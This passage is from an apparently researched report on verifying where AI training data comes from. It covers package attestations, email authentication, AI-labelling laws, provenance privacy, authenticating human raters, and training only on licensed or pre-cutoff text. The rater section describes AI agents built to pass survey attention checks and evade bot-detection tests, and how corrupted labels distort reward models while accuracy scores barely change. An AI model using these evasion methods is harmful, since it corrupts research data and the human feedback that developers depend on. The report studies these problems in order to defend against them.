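Attestations have the same problem. When PyPI introduced them, pip, the standard program for installing Python packages, didn't check them. Trail of Bits called this unacceptable in the long term, since an attestation protects users only if something verifies it. In the meantime, attestations mainly helped researchers and people investigating attacks. Martin-Jones describes in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* how they helped investigators trace how attackers had compromised Ultralytics, a Python project.

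Some npm users have begun to check evidence of where packages come from. Since November 2025, pnpm, a program that installs npm packages, has offered an optional setting that blocks a release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier release of the same package. Santos-Grueiro found the setting turned on in 4,516 public code repositories, which is few compared with the millions of packages on npm.

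The setting blocked installation of the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages. One release, semver 6.3.1, caused 14 of those failures. It fixed a security flaw, but a maintainer had published it by hand, without the attestation that a newer line of the package carried. Users responded by making exceptions, and 994 of the repositories exempted that exact release.

Users got limited protection in return. Only 17.5% of the npm packages in Santos-Grueiro's census of attacks had earlier evidence for the check to compare with, and about half of those came from two large campaigns. In a reconstruction of 12 attacks with stolen credentials, the setting flagged 17 of 41 malicious releases. The attackers could have got 15 of those 17 through by adding evidence of their own. Waiting one day before installing anything new would have stopped 36 of the 41.

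Part of this weakness would disappear if every package had attestations, because the check would have something to compare. Early users bear the full burden of broken installations but get only a fraction of the eventual benefit, so people have a good reason to wait for others to adopt the check first.

A few companies can drive adoption on the web because they decide what nearly everyone's browser accepts. Chrome requires publicly trusted website certificates to appear in public logs, and certificate authorities comply because a certificate that Chrome rejects is nearly useless. An earlier scheme, HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP), let each website choose whether to tell browsers to accept only certain keys. Few sites used it, many of those set it up wrongly, and a site that lost its keys could lock out its own visitors. Chrome eventually removed it.

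If the largest AI developers agreed to favour signed sources, they could push publishers to sign their data, as Chrome pushed certificate authorities to log certificates by rejecting unlogged ones. Each developer would still be tempted to train on the unsigned text that the others refused. Chrome gave up very little, because a site could easily replace an unlogged certificate with a logged one, but a developer can't ask the author of an old web page to sign it.

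### Email on Australian government domains

Proof of origin for email has become widespread among Australian government domains. A domain's owner can publish a DMARC record, which tells receiving servers to reject or quarantine messages that falsely claim to come from that domain. In 2018, only 5% of Australian government domains had effective DMARC protection. By May 2025, 85% did, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD).

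Every quarter, ASD scans the domains externally and sends each government body a report on its weaknesses. Government policy directs central bodies to follow the principles in ASD's security manual, although ASD describes this setting as a recommended minimum. The mandate is weaker than the one for application control, which only 48% of bodies said they had met at the required level.

The 85% figure overstates adoption by the typical body. The share of protected domains jumped from 66% to 85% at the very end of the period because a few bodies with many domains improved their settings. Only 52% of bodies had protected at least 90% of their domains, up from 49% two years earlier.

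Measurement can't be the whole explanation either, because the same scans found effective encryption on only about a third of government web servers. DMARC is probably easier to adopt. A domain that never sends email needs only a couple of short records, while somebody has to configure and maintain encryption on every web server. ASD also says the encryption result is poor partly because it has found more badly configured servers.

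Email also had the advantage that receiving servers could already run DMARC checks, so a government body that set up DMARC got protection from impersonation straight away, without having to persuade citizens to install anything. Since February 2024, Gmail and Yahoo have also required bulk senders to publish a DMARC record, though they accept a weaker setting than ASD does.

Crawlers do not yet check signatures on articles. A government could copy ASD's method by scanning public websites for valid signatures and telling each agency how it compares with the others. This would suit official statistics and legal texts, which have a known publisher and which AI developers want. But until crawlers check the signatures, agencies' only reason to sign would be to compare well in the government's report.

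### What the law requires

Legislators have mostly tried to solve the incentive problem by requiring AI companies to mark their output, which the companies can do automatically and at little cost per item.

| Rule | Who must act | What they must do | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of generative AI | Mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale |
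| California AI Transparency Act | AI providers with over a million monthly users | Put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and offer a free tool that detects it | 2 August 2026 |
| The same Act | Large online platforms | Show users the provenance data in a file, and not knowingly remove it where that is feasible | 1 January 2027 |
| The same Act | Makers of cameras, phones and other recording devices | Offer a hidden record of the device and the time, switched on by default | New devices from 1 January 2028 |
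| China's labelling measures | AI services and online platforms | Add visible labels and hidden metadata, and check uploads for that metadata | 1 September 2025 |

The California dates come from the amendment that Governor Newsom signed in October 2025. Indicator also lists India, South Korea and Vietnam among the places that have approved rules on AI labels or are about to apply them.

The EU's rule is the broadest for text, and it was the main reason Anthropic and OpenAI began watermarking text in 2026. A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply. Its first draft, from December 2025, called for combining several techniques, such as signed metadata and a hidden watermark, on the grounds that no single one was enough.

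China's measures require the most of platforms. A platform that finds AI metadata in an upload must label it as AI-generated. If there is no metadata but the user says AI made the item, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither, the platform has to fall back on detection, as Figma does for unlisted programs, and it labels the item as suspected AI-generated if it detects signs of AI.

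California's rule for platforms will target the problem The Washington Post found by forbidding large platforms from knowingly stripping provenance records. It could therefore increase the supply of verifiable pictures far more than another company joining the C2PA committee would.

Almost all of these duties concern synthetic content, and a developer can use the resulting marks only as a denylist. Suppose 24% of new pages are synthetic, and a detectable mark survives on half of those. After the developer removes every marked page, 12 of every 88 remaining pages, or about 14%, are still synthetic. That may be tolerable for accidental contamination, but a poisoner can avoid the mark.

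California's rule for recording devices is the exception. From 2028, it should produce a growing stock of pictures and recordings with evidence that a real device captured them. Photographers won't have to do anything, and attestations spread on PyPI under the same condition. But the rule has no counterpart for writing, and one would be hard to draft because a keyboard can't distinguish composing from copying.

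### The privacy objection

A record that proves where a picture came from can also reveal to a government or an employer who took it. *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, published by the human rights group WITNESS in July 2026, describes this danger. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, quotes its example of a documentary filmmaker whose distributors require Content Credentials. She entered her name and email address when she installed her editing software, which by default attaches her account details to every file she exports. She later films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group, but the file contains her name.

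She could have turned the setting off, but she had never opened the menu containing it. WITNESS also warns that removing the name may not be enough. Someone who collects a photographer's work over several months can work out where the photographer goes by combining times, places and device details that aren't sensitive on their own. Checking a file can also leave a record of who checked it.

C2PA addresses privacy concerns mainly by not requiring a signature to identify a person. The coalition moved personal identity out of the core standard and into an optional extension, a change that World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* examines. The standard also lets an editor remove sensitive statements from earlier records. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes ways to sign under a pseudonym or anonymously. C2PA has also published an assessment of possible harms,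 which draws on consultations by WITNESS, a coalition member.

This answers the objection to the technology better than the objection to how people will use it. Optional privacy didn't help the filmmaker, because the software maker had chosen the default. Changing that default would fix her case, but it wouldn't stop a government from requiring journalists to register their identity before their work could carry verified credentials. WITNESS points out that such a requirement would need no change to the standard. WITNESS generally supports AI transparency rules and took part in work on the EU's code of practice, so its warning is about safeguards and isn't a call to abandon provenance.

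Privacy also makes it harder for developers to keep out bad data. Google says its Pixel 10 phones sign every picture with a different key, so that nobody can use the signatures to link two pictures to the same phone. This protects attackers as well as photographers. A developer who found 250 poisoned pictures with valid Pixel signatures couldn't tell from those signatures whether they came from one phone or 250, so couldn't block the source without rejecting everybody else's Pixel pictures.

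## Can the people who rate and test AI systems be authenticated?

A developer can train on a good article without knowing who wrote it, but a rating is of little use unless a person made it. Developers pay people to compare a chatbot's answers because they want to learn where those answers differ from what people prefer.

Suppose people prefer the longer of two answers 40% of the time, while a chatbot acting as judge picks it 90% of the time. If raters hand 30% of their comparisons to the chatbot, 55% of the ratings will favour longer answers, and training will push the model towards answers that most people don't want. This happens whenever the chatbot makes more than a fifth of the judgements.

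The developer might not notice corrupted ratings. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) deliberately corrupted some of the labels used to train reward models, which learn to predict human ratings. Corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the strength of what the models learned but hardly changed the standard accuracy score.

Platforms have workable ways to establish that a rater is a real person. Showing that this person did the judging is much harder.

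### How much crowd work do models do?

Most of the evidence comes from academic surveys and small writing tasks, not from the workforces that AI companies hire. The same platforms serve both purposes, though. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, questioned 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. Of these, 58 had used crowd workers to evaluate model output, and 44 had seen signs of workers using language models. (Nine of the 155 people who completed the questionnaire admitted using AI to fill in parts of it.)

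In the best-known early estimate, from 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues calculated that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers had used a language model to summarise a text. Summarising suits language models unusually well, so the figure may not apply to other tasks.

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a more ordinary survey, about drones and privacy, in July and August 2025. Software on the page recorded typing, copying and pasting. Xu and Malkin treated participants as suspect if they copied a question and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted something for every written answer, or admitted using a model. These rules flagged 8% of participants on Prolific, a platform popular with academics, and 84% on Mechanical Turk. There were no confirmed cases to test the rules against, so both figures are estimates of suspicious behaviour.

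In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) looked for AI agents that complete whole surveys. They tried 12 tests on agents and on 211 people they had met in person, then kept the five that agents often failed but people almost never did. One analysed typing patterns, and two hid instructions in transparent text that only software would read. Together, the five tests wrongly flagged 2.4% of the people.

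A third study, which Prolific paid for, used the company's own detector. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports its results.

| Study | What it counted | Mechanical Turk | Other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | People who seemed to use a model for written answers | 84% | 8% (Prolific) |
| Zhang and colleagues | People who failed a test for AI agents | 41% | 6% (Prolific) to 20% (Qualtrics) |
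| Prolific's study | Surveys that a chatbot may have completed | 16% | Under 1% (12 companies together) |

All three studies found Mechanical Turk far worse than its competitors. Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026. Prolific's 6% in the second row isn't statistically distinguishable from the 2.4% among people tested in person. The figures in the last row are the least certain because Prolific has a financial interest in the result, the participants all had high approval ratings, and outside researchers can't examine the detector.

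People who ask a chatbot for help are probably more common than agents, and Zhang and colleagues warn that their tests may miss such people. In a 2024 study, about 34% of a Prolific sample said they had used AI for written answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study in which 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open question. One answer included the words "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". But 45% is an upper limit, since people also copy and paste for innocent reasons. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 31% copied or pasted at least once, but only 23% met the stricter rules for suspicion.

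The effect of model use on the results is harder to determine. In the drone survey, 30% of the apparently human answers to one question included a request for data to be deleted, compared with 11% of the suspected model answers. But 41 of the 46 suspected model users were on Mechanical Turk, while only 8 of the other 153 participants were, so the gap may be due as much to the platform as to the chatbots.

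### An AI that passes attention checks

Survey companies have traditionally used attention checks, such as an instruction to choose the third option, to catch careless participants. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program to test whether these checks still worked. For each survey, the program gave OpenAI's o4-mini model a random age, income, education and home state, about 500 words of general instructions, and a record of its earlier answers.

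The program failed 10 of 6,000 attention checks. One question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time. It also declined 97.7% of the tasks meant to expose a machine's abilities, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly. A survey cost about five cents to complete and might pay $1.50.

A few fake participants could change a close result. Westwood analyzed seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, averaging about 1,600 respondents each. Adding 10 to 52 biased respondents would have changed which candidate was ahead. A close comparison between two chatbots would be just as easy to reverse.

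However, to save time, Westwood collected the answers with the program's imitation of typing and mouse movements turned off. The 99.8% result therefore shows that attention checks no longer work, but not that an agent can get past software that analyzes typing. When Zhang and colleagues gave commercial agents an expanded version of Westwood's instructions, typing patterns alone were enough to identify every agent that worked without human help.

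Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) add in *Reply to Westwood* that Westwood never tested whether an agent could join a managed panel, build a believable history and stay there unnoticed. The objection is fair, although one of the coauthors works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

Zhang's team also had an expert build an agent with full knowledge of the tests. It evaded all four tests it targeted, but it took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. The agent would therefore lose money on surveys that pay this little, but it would make a profit on a specialist rating task that paid $20. Somebody who wanted to bias the ratings might also accept a loss.

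### What each remedy proves

| Remedy | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted panel | The account has a long, consistent history | Whether its owner did this task unaided |
| Identity check | A real, named person opened the account | Who is using it now |
| Personhood credential | A real person holds the account and can't open unlimited others | Who is using it now |
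| Behavioural record | How an answer got into the form | Who thought of it |
| Supervised session | This person gave this answer without visible help | Whether the answer is careful or correct |

A vetted panel is an allowlist of people. According to Rothschild and colleagues, platforms such as Prolific and CloudResearch keep a lasting identity for each member, check members' devices and look for unusual patterns across many surveys. Westwood wants panel companies to disclose how often they recheck members' identities, how many surveys each member may take, and whether members log in from where they claim to live. A developer buying ratings could ask for the same information.

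Identity checks are weaker than they look because people sell their accounts. Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts offering Mechanical Turk worker numbers for sale. It also quotes a researcher, Litman, who found that many apparent bots were people abroad who spoke little English. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* traced a black market in European accounts for AI training work, which pays much more in Europe than in poorer countries. A buyer may provide conscientious human ratings, but the developer would have the wrong person and country on record.

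Personhood credentials are meant to show that an account belongs to a real person without revealing who it is. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, set two requirements. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, and nobody can trace what that person does with it. For a rater, it might work like this:

1. A tax office confirms that she is a real person who has no credential from it yet, and issues one to her phone.
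2. A rating platform asks for proof of personhood. Her phone replies with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation showing that she holds a valid credential without revealing which one.
3. The platform opens an account under a pseudonym that works only there. The tax office doesn't learn that she joined, and other platforms can't link their accounts to this one.
4. If the platform bans her, it can refuse any new account that relies on the same credential.

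Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single organisation can shut a person out. Someone with credentials from four issuers could then open up to four accounts. Credentials would also expire or need rechecking, which makes them less worth selling.

A platform that pays its raters will often need their names anyway. In that case, the raters' identities would be hidden mainly from the developer, who could still confirm that 500 ratings came from 500 different people.

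Behavioural records have worked well for detecting pasted text, but a rater comparing two answers may only need to click once. The signals that would remain, such as mouse clicks and tab switching, were weak in Xu and Malkin's data. Suspected model users clicked the mouse about as often as everyone else. Classifying participants by how often they switched browser tabs was correct for 80% of them, but labelling everyone human would have been correct for 77%.

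In a supervised session, someone watches the rater work, in person or by video. Rilla and colleagues consider live video sessions with spoken answers the highest level of verification on their list. But these sessions require far more staff, and recording them creates privacy problems.

### A verified person with a chatbot

The main objection to authenticating raters is that a verified person can still paste in a model's answer. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) reports that, after the 2025 paper, Westwood said the technology to verify real human participation exists and only the will is missing. But according to the paper itself, an identity check at the start doesn't guarantee that a human finishes the survey. Adler and colleagues also admit that a service may struggle to tell when somebody hands an account to an AI after signing up.

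One reply is that verification limits the scale of the fraud. At Westwood's prices, an agent that completes 20 surveys a day on each account would earn its owner $29 a day from one account and $29,000 from a thousand. Limiting people to a few accounts each removes most of that profit, and makes bans effective because a cheat can't keep opening new accounts. This is a good defence against an organised fraudster or a saboteur, but it does nothing about a thousand genuine raters who each consult the same chatbot and so give the developer much the same opinion.

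The evidence is mixed on whether most people will cooperate if the platform asks them to and makes cheating awkward. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, their detection rules flagged nobody, compared with four of 50 without the request. A difference that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time. In later work by Veselovsky's team, up to 24% of participants used a model despite being asked not to.

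Xu and Malkin also blocked copying and pasting for 51 people on Mechanical Turk, but many still didn't do the work properly. At least 27.5% still seemed to use a model, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. Keystroke data was missing for 14%, who may have disabled the recording software. In a survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, some researchers recommended fairer pay and more interesting tasks, which would give people less reason to avoid the work, but the survey didn't test whether these changes help.

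Supervision is the most direct answer to the objection, and a developer needn't supervise everyone. In the example about longer answers, honest raters chose the longer one 40% of the time and the contaminated group 55%. With 500 supervised and 500 unsupervised ratings, that 15-point gap would be nearly five times the standard error, far too large to attribute to chance. The developer would have to assign raters to the two groups at random and consider whether being watched changes people's choices. The comparison could still reveal a problem with the ratings as a whole without the developer having to identify which raters cheated.

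### What verification costs

Carefully recruited raters can cost less than crowd workers once unusable work is discarded. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people and models interpret the word "they", crowd workers cost $40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers discarded the work of 23 out of 41 people for inattention and poor quality, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Local students cost $68.75. They were also more accurate than crowd workers who called themselves experts in English (80.8% to 68.5%), but the groups were too small for that to be conclusive.

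However, local students are a narrower group than a chatbot's users. Stricter proof of identity would narrow the pool of raters in other ways. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 850 million people have no official identity document, and they warn that refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential. If a developer accepts only documented raters, its model will learn less about what people without documents want. Westwood points out that harder tests to screen out bots also exclude people with less education and those working in a second language.

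Some raters will also be less candid if they think their employer or government could link them to their answers. Personhood credentials reduce this risk in principle, but Adler and colleagues expect some people to fear exposure even if the cryptography works.

Honest raters can also lose work through false alarms. A false-positive rate of 2.4% is low for one survey, but if the errors were independent, an honest rater tested on 50 tasks would have a 70% chance of being flagged at least once. A platform that banned people after a single flag would soon lose many of its best workers. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had seen model use, 17 had rejected work and seven had withheld payment, often on subjective evidence such as writing style.

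### When human origin is the wrong test

A genuine human rating can still be poor. Wu secretly swapped people's recorded preferences between pieces of text, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often make up an opinion when asked for one. Removing the most inconsistent raters from existing data changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

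*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit whether raters' condition at work, such as tiredness, affects their choices. If tired raters tend to prefer whichever answer is quicker to read, hiring more of them won't cancel the error. The paper presents this effect as a plausible hypothesis to test.

Models are already better than many crowd workers at some kinds of labelling. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowd workers classified texts from published studies. Models agreed with the human coders about as well as those coders agreed with one another, while the crowd workers agreed with the coders less than the models did. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build reward models, people working without AI tools produced worse preference data than people and models working together. The difference was greatest on objective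 tasks, where a model with tools can check the facts.

Whether a human has to make the judgement depends on what the judgement is for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes three roles for raters, which it calls extension, evidence and authority. A rater who applies a developer's written rules to new cases is extending the developer's judgement, and a model could do that if the developer regularly checked its decisions. A rater who marks a mathematical proof is giving evidence about a fact, so the developer should care whether the mark is right, not who gave it. But if a developer wants the public to decide how a chatbot should talk about religion, the answer has authority only if it comes from people, even if a model would answer more consistently.

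Velutharambath and colleagues asked researchers whether it is acceptable for crowd workers to use models. Of the 120 who answered, 61 accepted it in some situations, most often for correcting grammar, and only 14 said it was never acceptable. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend telling workers exactly what is allowed, then recording which tool they used, what kind of help it gave and how much they relied on it.

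For ratings, the record should also describe the rater. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a review of how language researchers report on their annotators, includes recruitment, screening, training, language ability, expertise and country of residence among its categories. A pseudonym and a note of which identity check the rater passed would help a developer trace a bad batch. The record could also include how long the rater had been working and, if a model suggested an answer, what the rater answered before seeing it. Without that first answer, nobody can tell whether the rater agreed with the model or merely accepted its suggestion.

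Velutharambath's team recorded much of this information about their own analysis. Two of them read 127 written answers and listed the themes, while a Qwen model did the same separately. The people found 26 themes, and the model added two they had missed, along with many near-duplicates. The paper names the model and the two themes it added, so a reader who distrusts the model can ignore them.

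## What would be lost by training only on certified data?

Nobody seems to have trained a large language model only on text certified as human. In the closest experiments, developers selected text by its licence or date. Models trained on openly licensed text did about as well as ordinary models of the same size and training budget. They were stronger in science and programming and weaker on everyday subjects. But there is far too little openly licensed text to train a model on the scale of today's best.

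### How much text would be left?

Developers are running short of human text even without an allowlist. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, projected that if trends continued, training sets would roughly match the whole stock of public human text in size sometime between 2026 and 2032. They thought synthetic data and more efficient learning might allow progress to continue after that.

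The largest allowlisted collections are very small compared with the datasets used to train current models. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) describes 7.6 terabytes of mostly English text and code from 30 sources, all openly licensed or out of copyright. Filtering and removing duplicates reduced this to 1.8 terabytes, or around 460 billion tokens at about four bytes per token, the ratio in the paper's training mix. Qwen3 8B, which the paper uses to represent current practice, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, nearly 80 times as many.

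Very little of the Common Pile is ordinary web text. The team searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for pages with an open Creative Commons licence and checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand, because a licence on a page may cover only one photograph on it. After filtering, 58 gigabytes remained, about 15 billion tokens.

In *Common Corpus*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) describe a second collection, which has about 2 trillion tokens in many languages. They consider it large enough only for small models.

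A private archive of the web from before 2022 would give a developer much more text, but it can't grow, while openly licensed text is growing quickly. Kandpal and colleagues estimate that about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later, so a developer who combined an open-licence rule with a 2022 cutoff would lose much of the collection.

### A corpus that stops at a date

Models trained on old text also go out of date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918, summarises earlier research showing that models do worse on text written after their training period. Making them larger doesn't solve the problem, and further training on newer text recovers only part of the loss.

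*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures how much worse models predict text from after their training cutoff, using bits per byte (higher is worse). Bits per byte were 42% higher on post-cutoff text than on earlier text for Llama 3.1 8B, which has a 2023 cutoff, and 41% higher for talkie, which has a 1930 cutoff. The increases are similar even though talkie's newer text can be decades past its cutoff and Llama's only a few years, so time since the cutoff is unlikely to be the only cause. Models may also predict older text better because some of it was in their training data.

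The language model talkie is the nearest thing to a test of an allowlist based on dates. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They also trained a second model, with the same design and amount of computing, on FineWeb, a filtered web crawl. Talkie did about as well as the second model on basic language and number tasks but worse on knowledge. Leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the knowledge gap.

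Levine and colleagues suspect the rest comes from scanning errors and the subjects that old publications cover. In their tests, training on text from conventional scanning software was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. AI-based scanning software was more accurate but sometimes inserted modern facts.

A 2022 cutoff would do much less damage, because most of the text is already digital and the model would miss only about five years of events, though that gap will grow every year.

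Levine and colleagues also had trouble enforcing their cutoff. They used a classifier to remove documents containing later phrases, but facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany still got into talkie. Such facts can come from misdated documents or from modern introductions and footnotes in old books.

Fine-tuning then brought in more modern influence. Nobody had written chatbot conversations by 1930, so the team took questions and answers from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopaedias. To improve the results, they had one Claude model rate talkie's answers and another converse with it. An earlier version of talkie wrote in listicles after this stage. A developer who wanted a purely human model would have to control the fine-tuning data and the raters as strictly as the books.

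### Models trained only on licensed text

The Common Pile contains a lot of text that few people would choose to read. Kandpal and colleagues trained a small model on each large source to estimate its quality, then repeated the better sources up to six times and included only a quarter of the patents.

| Source | Share of the filtered text | Share of the training mix |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 36% | 4% |
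| Scientific papers and abstracts | 19% | 34% |
| Program code | 14% | 13% |
| Stack Exchange questions and answers | 5% | 13% |
| Openly licensed web pages | 3% | 9% |
| Wikipedia and its sister sites | 3% | 9% |
| News | 0.02% | 0.04% |

To compare the datasets, the team trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each. These are some of the scores, in per cent. ARC consists of school science questions, and in HellaSwag the model picks the sentence that best continues a description of an everyday activity.

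| Training data | ARC | HellaSwag | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb, a carefully filtered crawl | 38.0 | 48.2 | 43.7 |
| OSCAR, a lightly filtered crawl | 35.4 | 40.8 | 40.9 |
| Common Pile | 38.0 | 39.9 | 40.8 |
| Common Corpus | 34.2 | 33.6 | 37.6 |
| KL3M, almost entirely government documents | 31.8 | 29.9 | 36.2 |

The Common Pile matched FineWeb on science but was more than eight points behind on HellaSwag. Kandpal and colleagues cite research finding that HellaSwag scores depend mostly on text such as personal blogs, tutorials, and writing about hobbies and sports, which the Common Pile largely lacks. The gardener's article on pruning apple trees is this kind of text.

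The team then trained two larger models, called Comma, with 7 billion parameters each. The first trained on 1 trillion tokens and averaged 54.7% on 11 tests. Five models of the same size, trained on the same amount of unlicensed text, averaged between 48.6% and 54.5%. But Comma's lead comes entirely from two programming tests. On the other nine tests, it averaged 58.9%, slightly behind four of the five other models, which averaged about 60%.

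The second Comma model trained on the same mix for twice as long, repeating some sources up to 16 times. It averaged 57.4%, between Llama 2 (55.8%) and DeepSeek's model (58.8%). Qwen3 8B scored 71.3%, but Kandpal and colleagues warn that this isn't a fair comparison, because Qwen3 had 18 times the training budget. The gap in budget still shows a drawback of the allowlist, since a developer would have to repeat the filtered Common Pile nearly 80 times to train for as long as Qwen3.

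Common Corpus has been tested only on very small models. Langlais and colleagues' 1.2-billion-parameter model nearly matched Google's Gemma 3 1B at choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair across many languages (79.7% versus 79.9%). It scored 52.6% at choosing the right ending for a story, compared with Gemma's 59.4%. Guessing would score 50% on either test, so the model had learned a good deal of grammar but little about how events follow one another.

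### Licensed text can still be synthetic

Developers built all these collections to avoid copyright problems, so they don't test what happens when a developer excludes synthetic text. Kandpal and colleagues left datasets generated by language models out of the Common Pile, but only because nobody knows who may license such text. They didn't screen the rest for AI writing. They assembled the collection in late 2024, so chatbots may well have written some of its recent papers, forum answers and web pages.

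Common Corpus contains text that a language model has altered. Langlais and colleagues used the model to correct scanning errors in old documents, and they acknowledge that it can rewrite the text on badly damaged pages rather than only correct it.

A licence can also be false. Kandpal and colleagues use the term "license laundering" for reposting somebody else's work under an open licence. They excluded OpenAlex, a catalogue of scientific papers, and a collection of YouTube transcripts because they couldn't trust the licences. Common Corpus includes both sources. An allowlist of human writing would have the same weakness, because anyone can post a chatbot's essay as their own.

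It is hard to predict whether requiring certified human origin would exclude more text than requiring certified licences. It could exclude less, because developers could use copyrighted novels and newspapers with permission. It could also exclude more, because adding a Creative Commons notice to a website takes a minute, while authors have no comparably easy way to prove that they wrote their own text.

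### Who would be left out?

Smaller languages lose more because they have less text to begin with. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 36 billion Dutch tokens with permissive licences. Municipal council papers make up 39% of it. The team excluded Wikipedia because its licence might require anyone who trains a model on it to release the model on the same terms.

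An automated search of seven web crawls found 2.8 billion tokens of Dutch text with Creative Commons licences, including duplicates. To exclude all wrongly licensed pages, Van Oort and colleagues kept only domains they had checked by hand. That left 37 million words, or about 1.5% of the tokens. They limited the work by checking only domains with more than 250,000 words. At 800 words an article, the gardener would have needed over 300 articles before anyone checked her licence.

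Ordinary filters can exclude people too. Van Oort and colleagues note that language-detection software may rate dialects as "less Dutch" and discard them, so they inspected samples and adjusted the thresholds for each collection.

They also had to find text elsewhere. About a fifth of the Dutch tokens are synthetic, mostly YouTube transcripts that a model translated from English and Spanish. They added these partly to include a wider range of authors. For the final model, the project added about 25 billion more Dutch tokens under agreements with news publishers and other partners. A developer with money can therefore buy access to some of the text an allowlist excludes, but other developers won't be able to use that text.

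A strict rule of human origin would exclude those translated transcripts and the work of anyone else who relies on AI to reach readers in another language. Suppose a nurse in Lisbon writes in Portuguese about treating burns and has a chatbot translate her article into English. The knowledge in the translation is hers, even though the chatbot generated the English wording. If the developer excludes the translation and she never published the original, the model learns nothing from her.

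An unrestricted crawl doesn't represent everyone either. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites research showing that younger men write a disproportionate share of web text. A source list would replace some of that bias with a bias toward officials, patent lawyers and scientists. Works old enough to be out of copyright also contain the prejudices of their time, so Langlais and colleagues built a classifier to find toxic passages in them.

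### What would a list of .edu and .gov sites keep?

The simplest source list admits whole types of domain. The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026) reports that about 10% of .com pages showed signs of AI writing, compared with roughly 1% of .edu and .gov pages. It suggests commercial sites have more AI text because they publish pages mainly to attract search traffic.

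Pew Research Center's *Signs of AI authorship are less common in .edu and .gov domains* also gives the number of pages of each type. In the first half of 2026, the sample had 41,116 .com pages, 6,363 .org pages, 1,571 .edu pages and 669 .gov pages. These counts show how much human writing each list would keep, if the detector's verdicts are roughly right:

| Domains on the list | Admitted pages that the detector flags | Unflagged pages that the list keeps |
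|---|---|---|
| .edu and .gov | 1.0% | 5% |
| .edu, .gov and .org | 3.6% | 18% |
| All four | 8.4% | 100% |

A developer who trains only on .edu and .gov pages cuts the flagged share to about an eighth of what it was, but gives up 95% of the apparently human pages. The real improvement may be smaller, because Visokay and colleagues estimated higher shares for both groups, which imply only a fivefold difference. But Pew's detector already flagged about half a per cent of .edu and .gov pages in early 2021, before ChatGPT, so some of the 1% still flagged is probably human.

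The remaining pages would also cover an unusually narrow range. Both types of domain belong almost entirely to American institutions, so the list would leave out the British and Indian governments. KL3M came last in the comparison of training data, which suggests that a model performs worse when it learns mainly from official documents.

### Training on synthetic data that someone has checked

Excluding all synthetic data also throws away some that would improve a model. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers can keep using synthetic data if they check it and discard the bad items. Recognising a good answer is often much easier than producing one.

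They tested this on the task of finding the eigenvalues of a five-by-five matrix, which is a grid of numbers. Eigenvalues describe how the matrix stretches space. Standard software computes them exactly, so answers are easy to check.

1. The team trained a model, the generator, on 200,000 solved examples. Its answers to new examples were within 1% of the truth about 20% of the time.
2. They had it answer up to 10 million new examples.
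3. A checker compared each answer with the true one and removed those that were more than 1% off.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on the answers that were left.

With a perfect checker, accuracy nearly doubled. When the team skipped the third step, the new model did worse than the generator, even though it trained on 50 times as many examples.

The generator couldn't reliably check its own answers. When it produced 50 candidates per example, at least one was right 60% of the time, but the one it rated most probable was right only 19% of the time.

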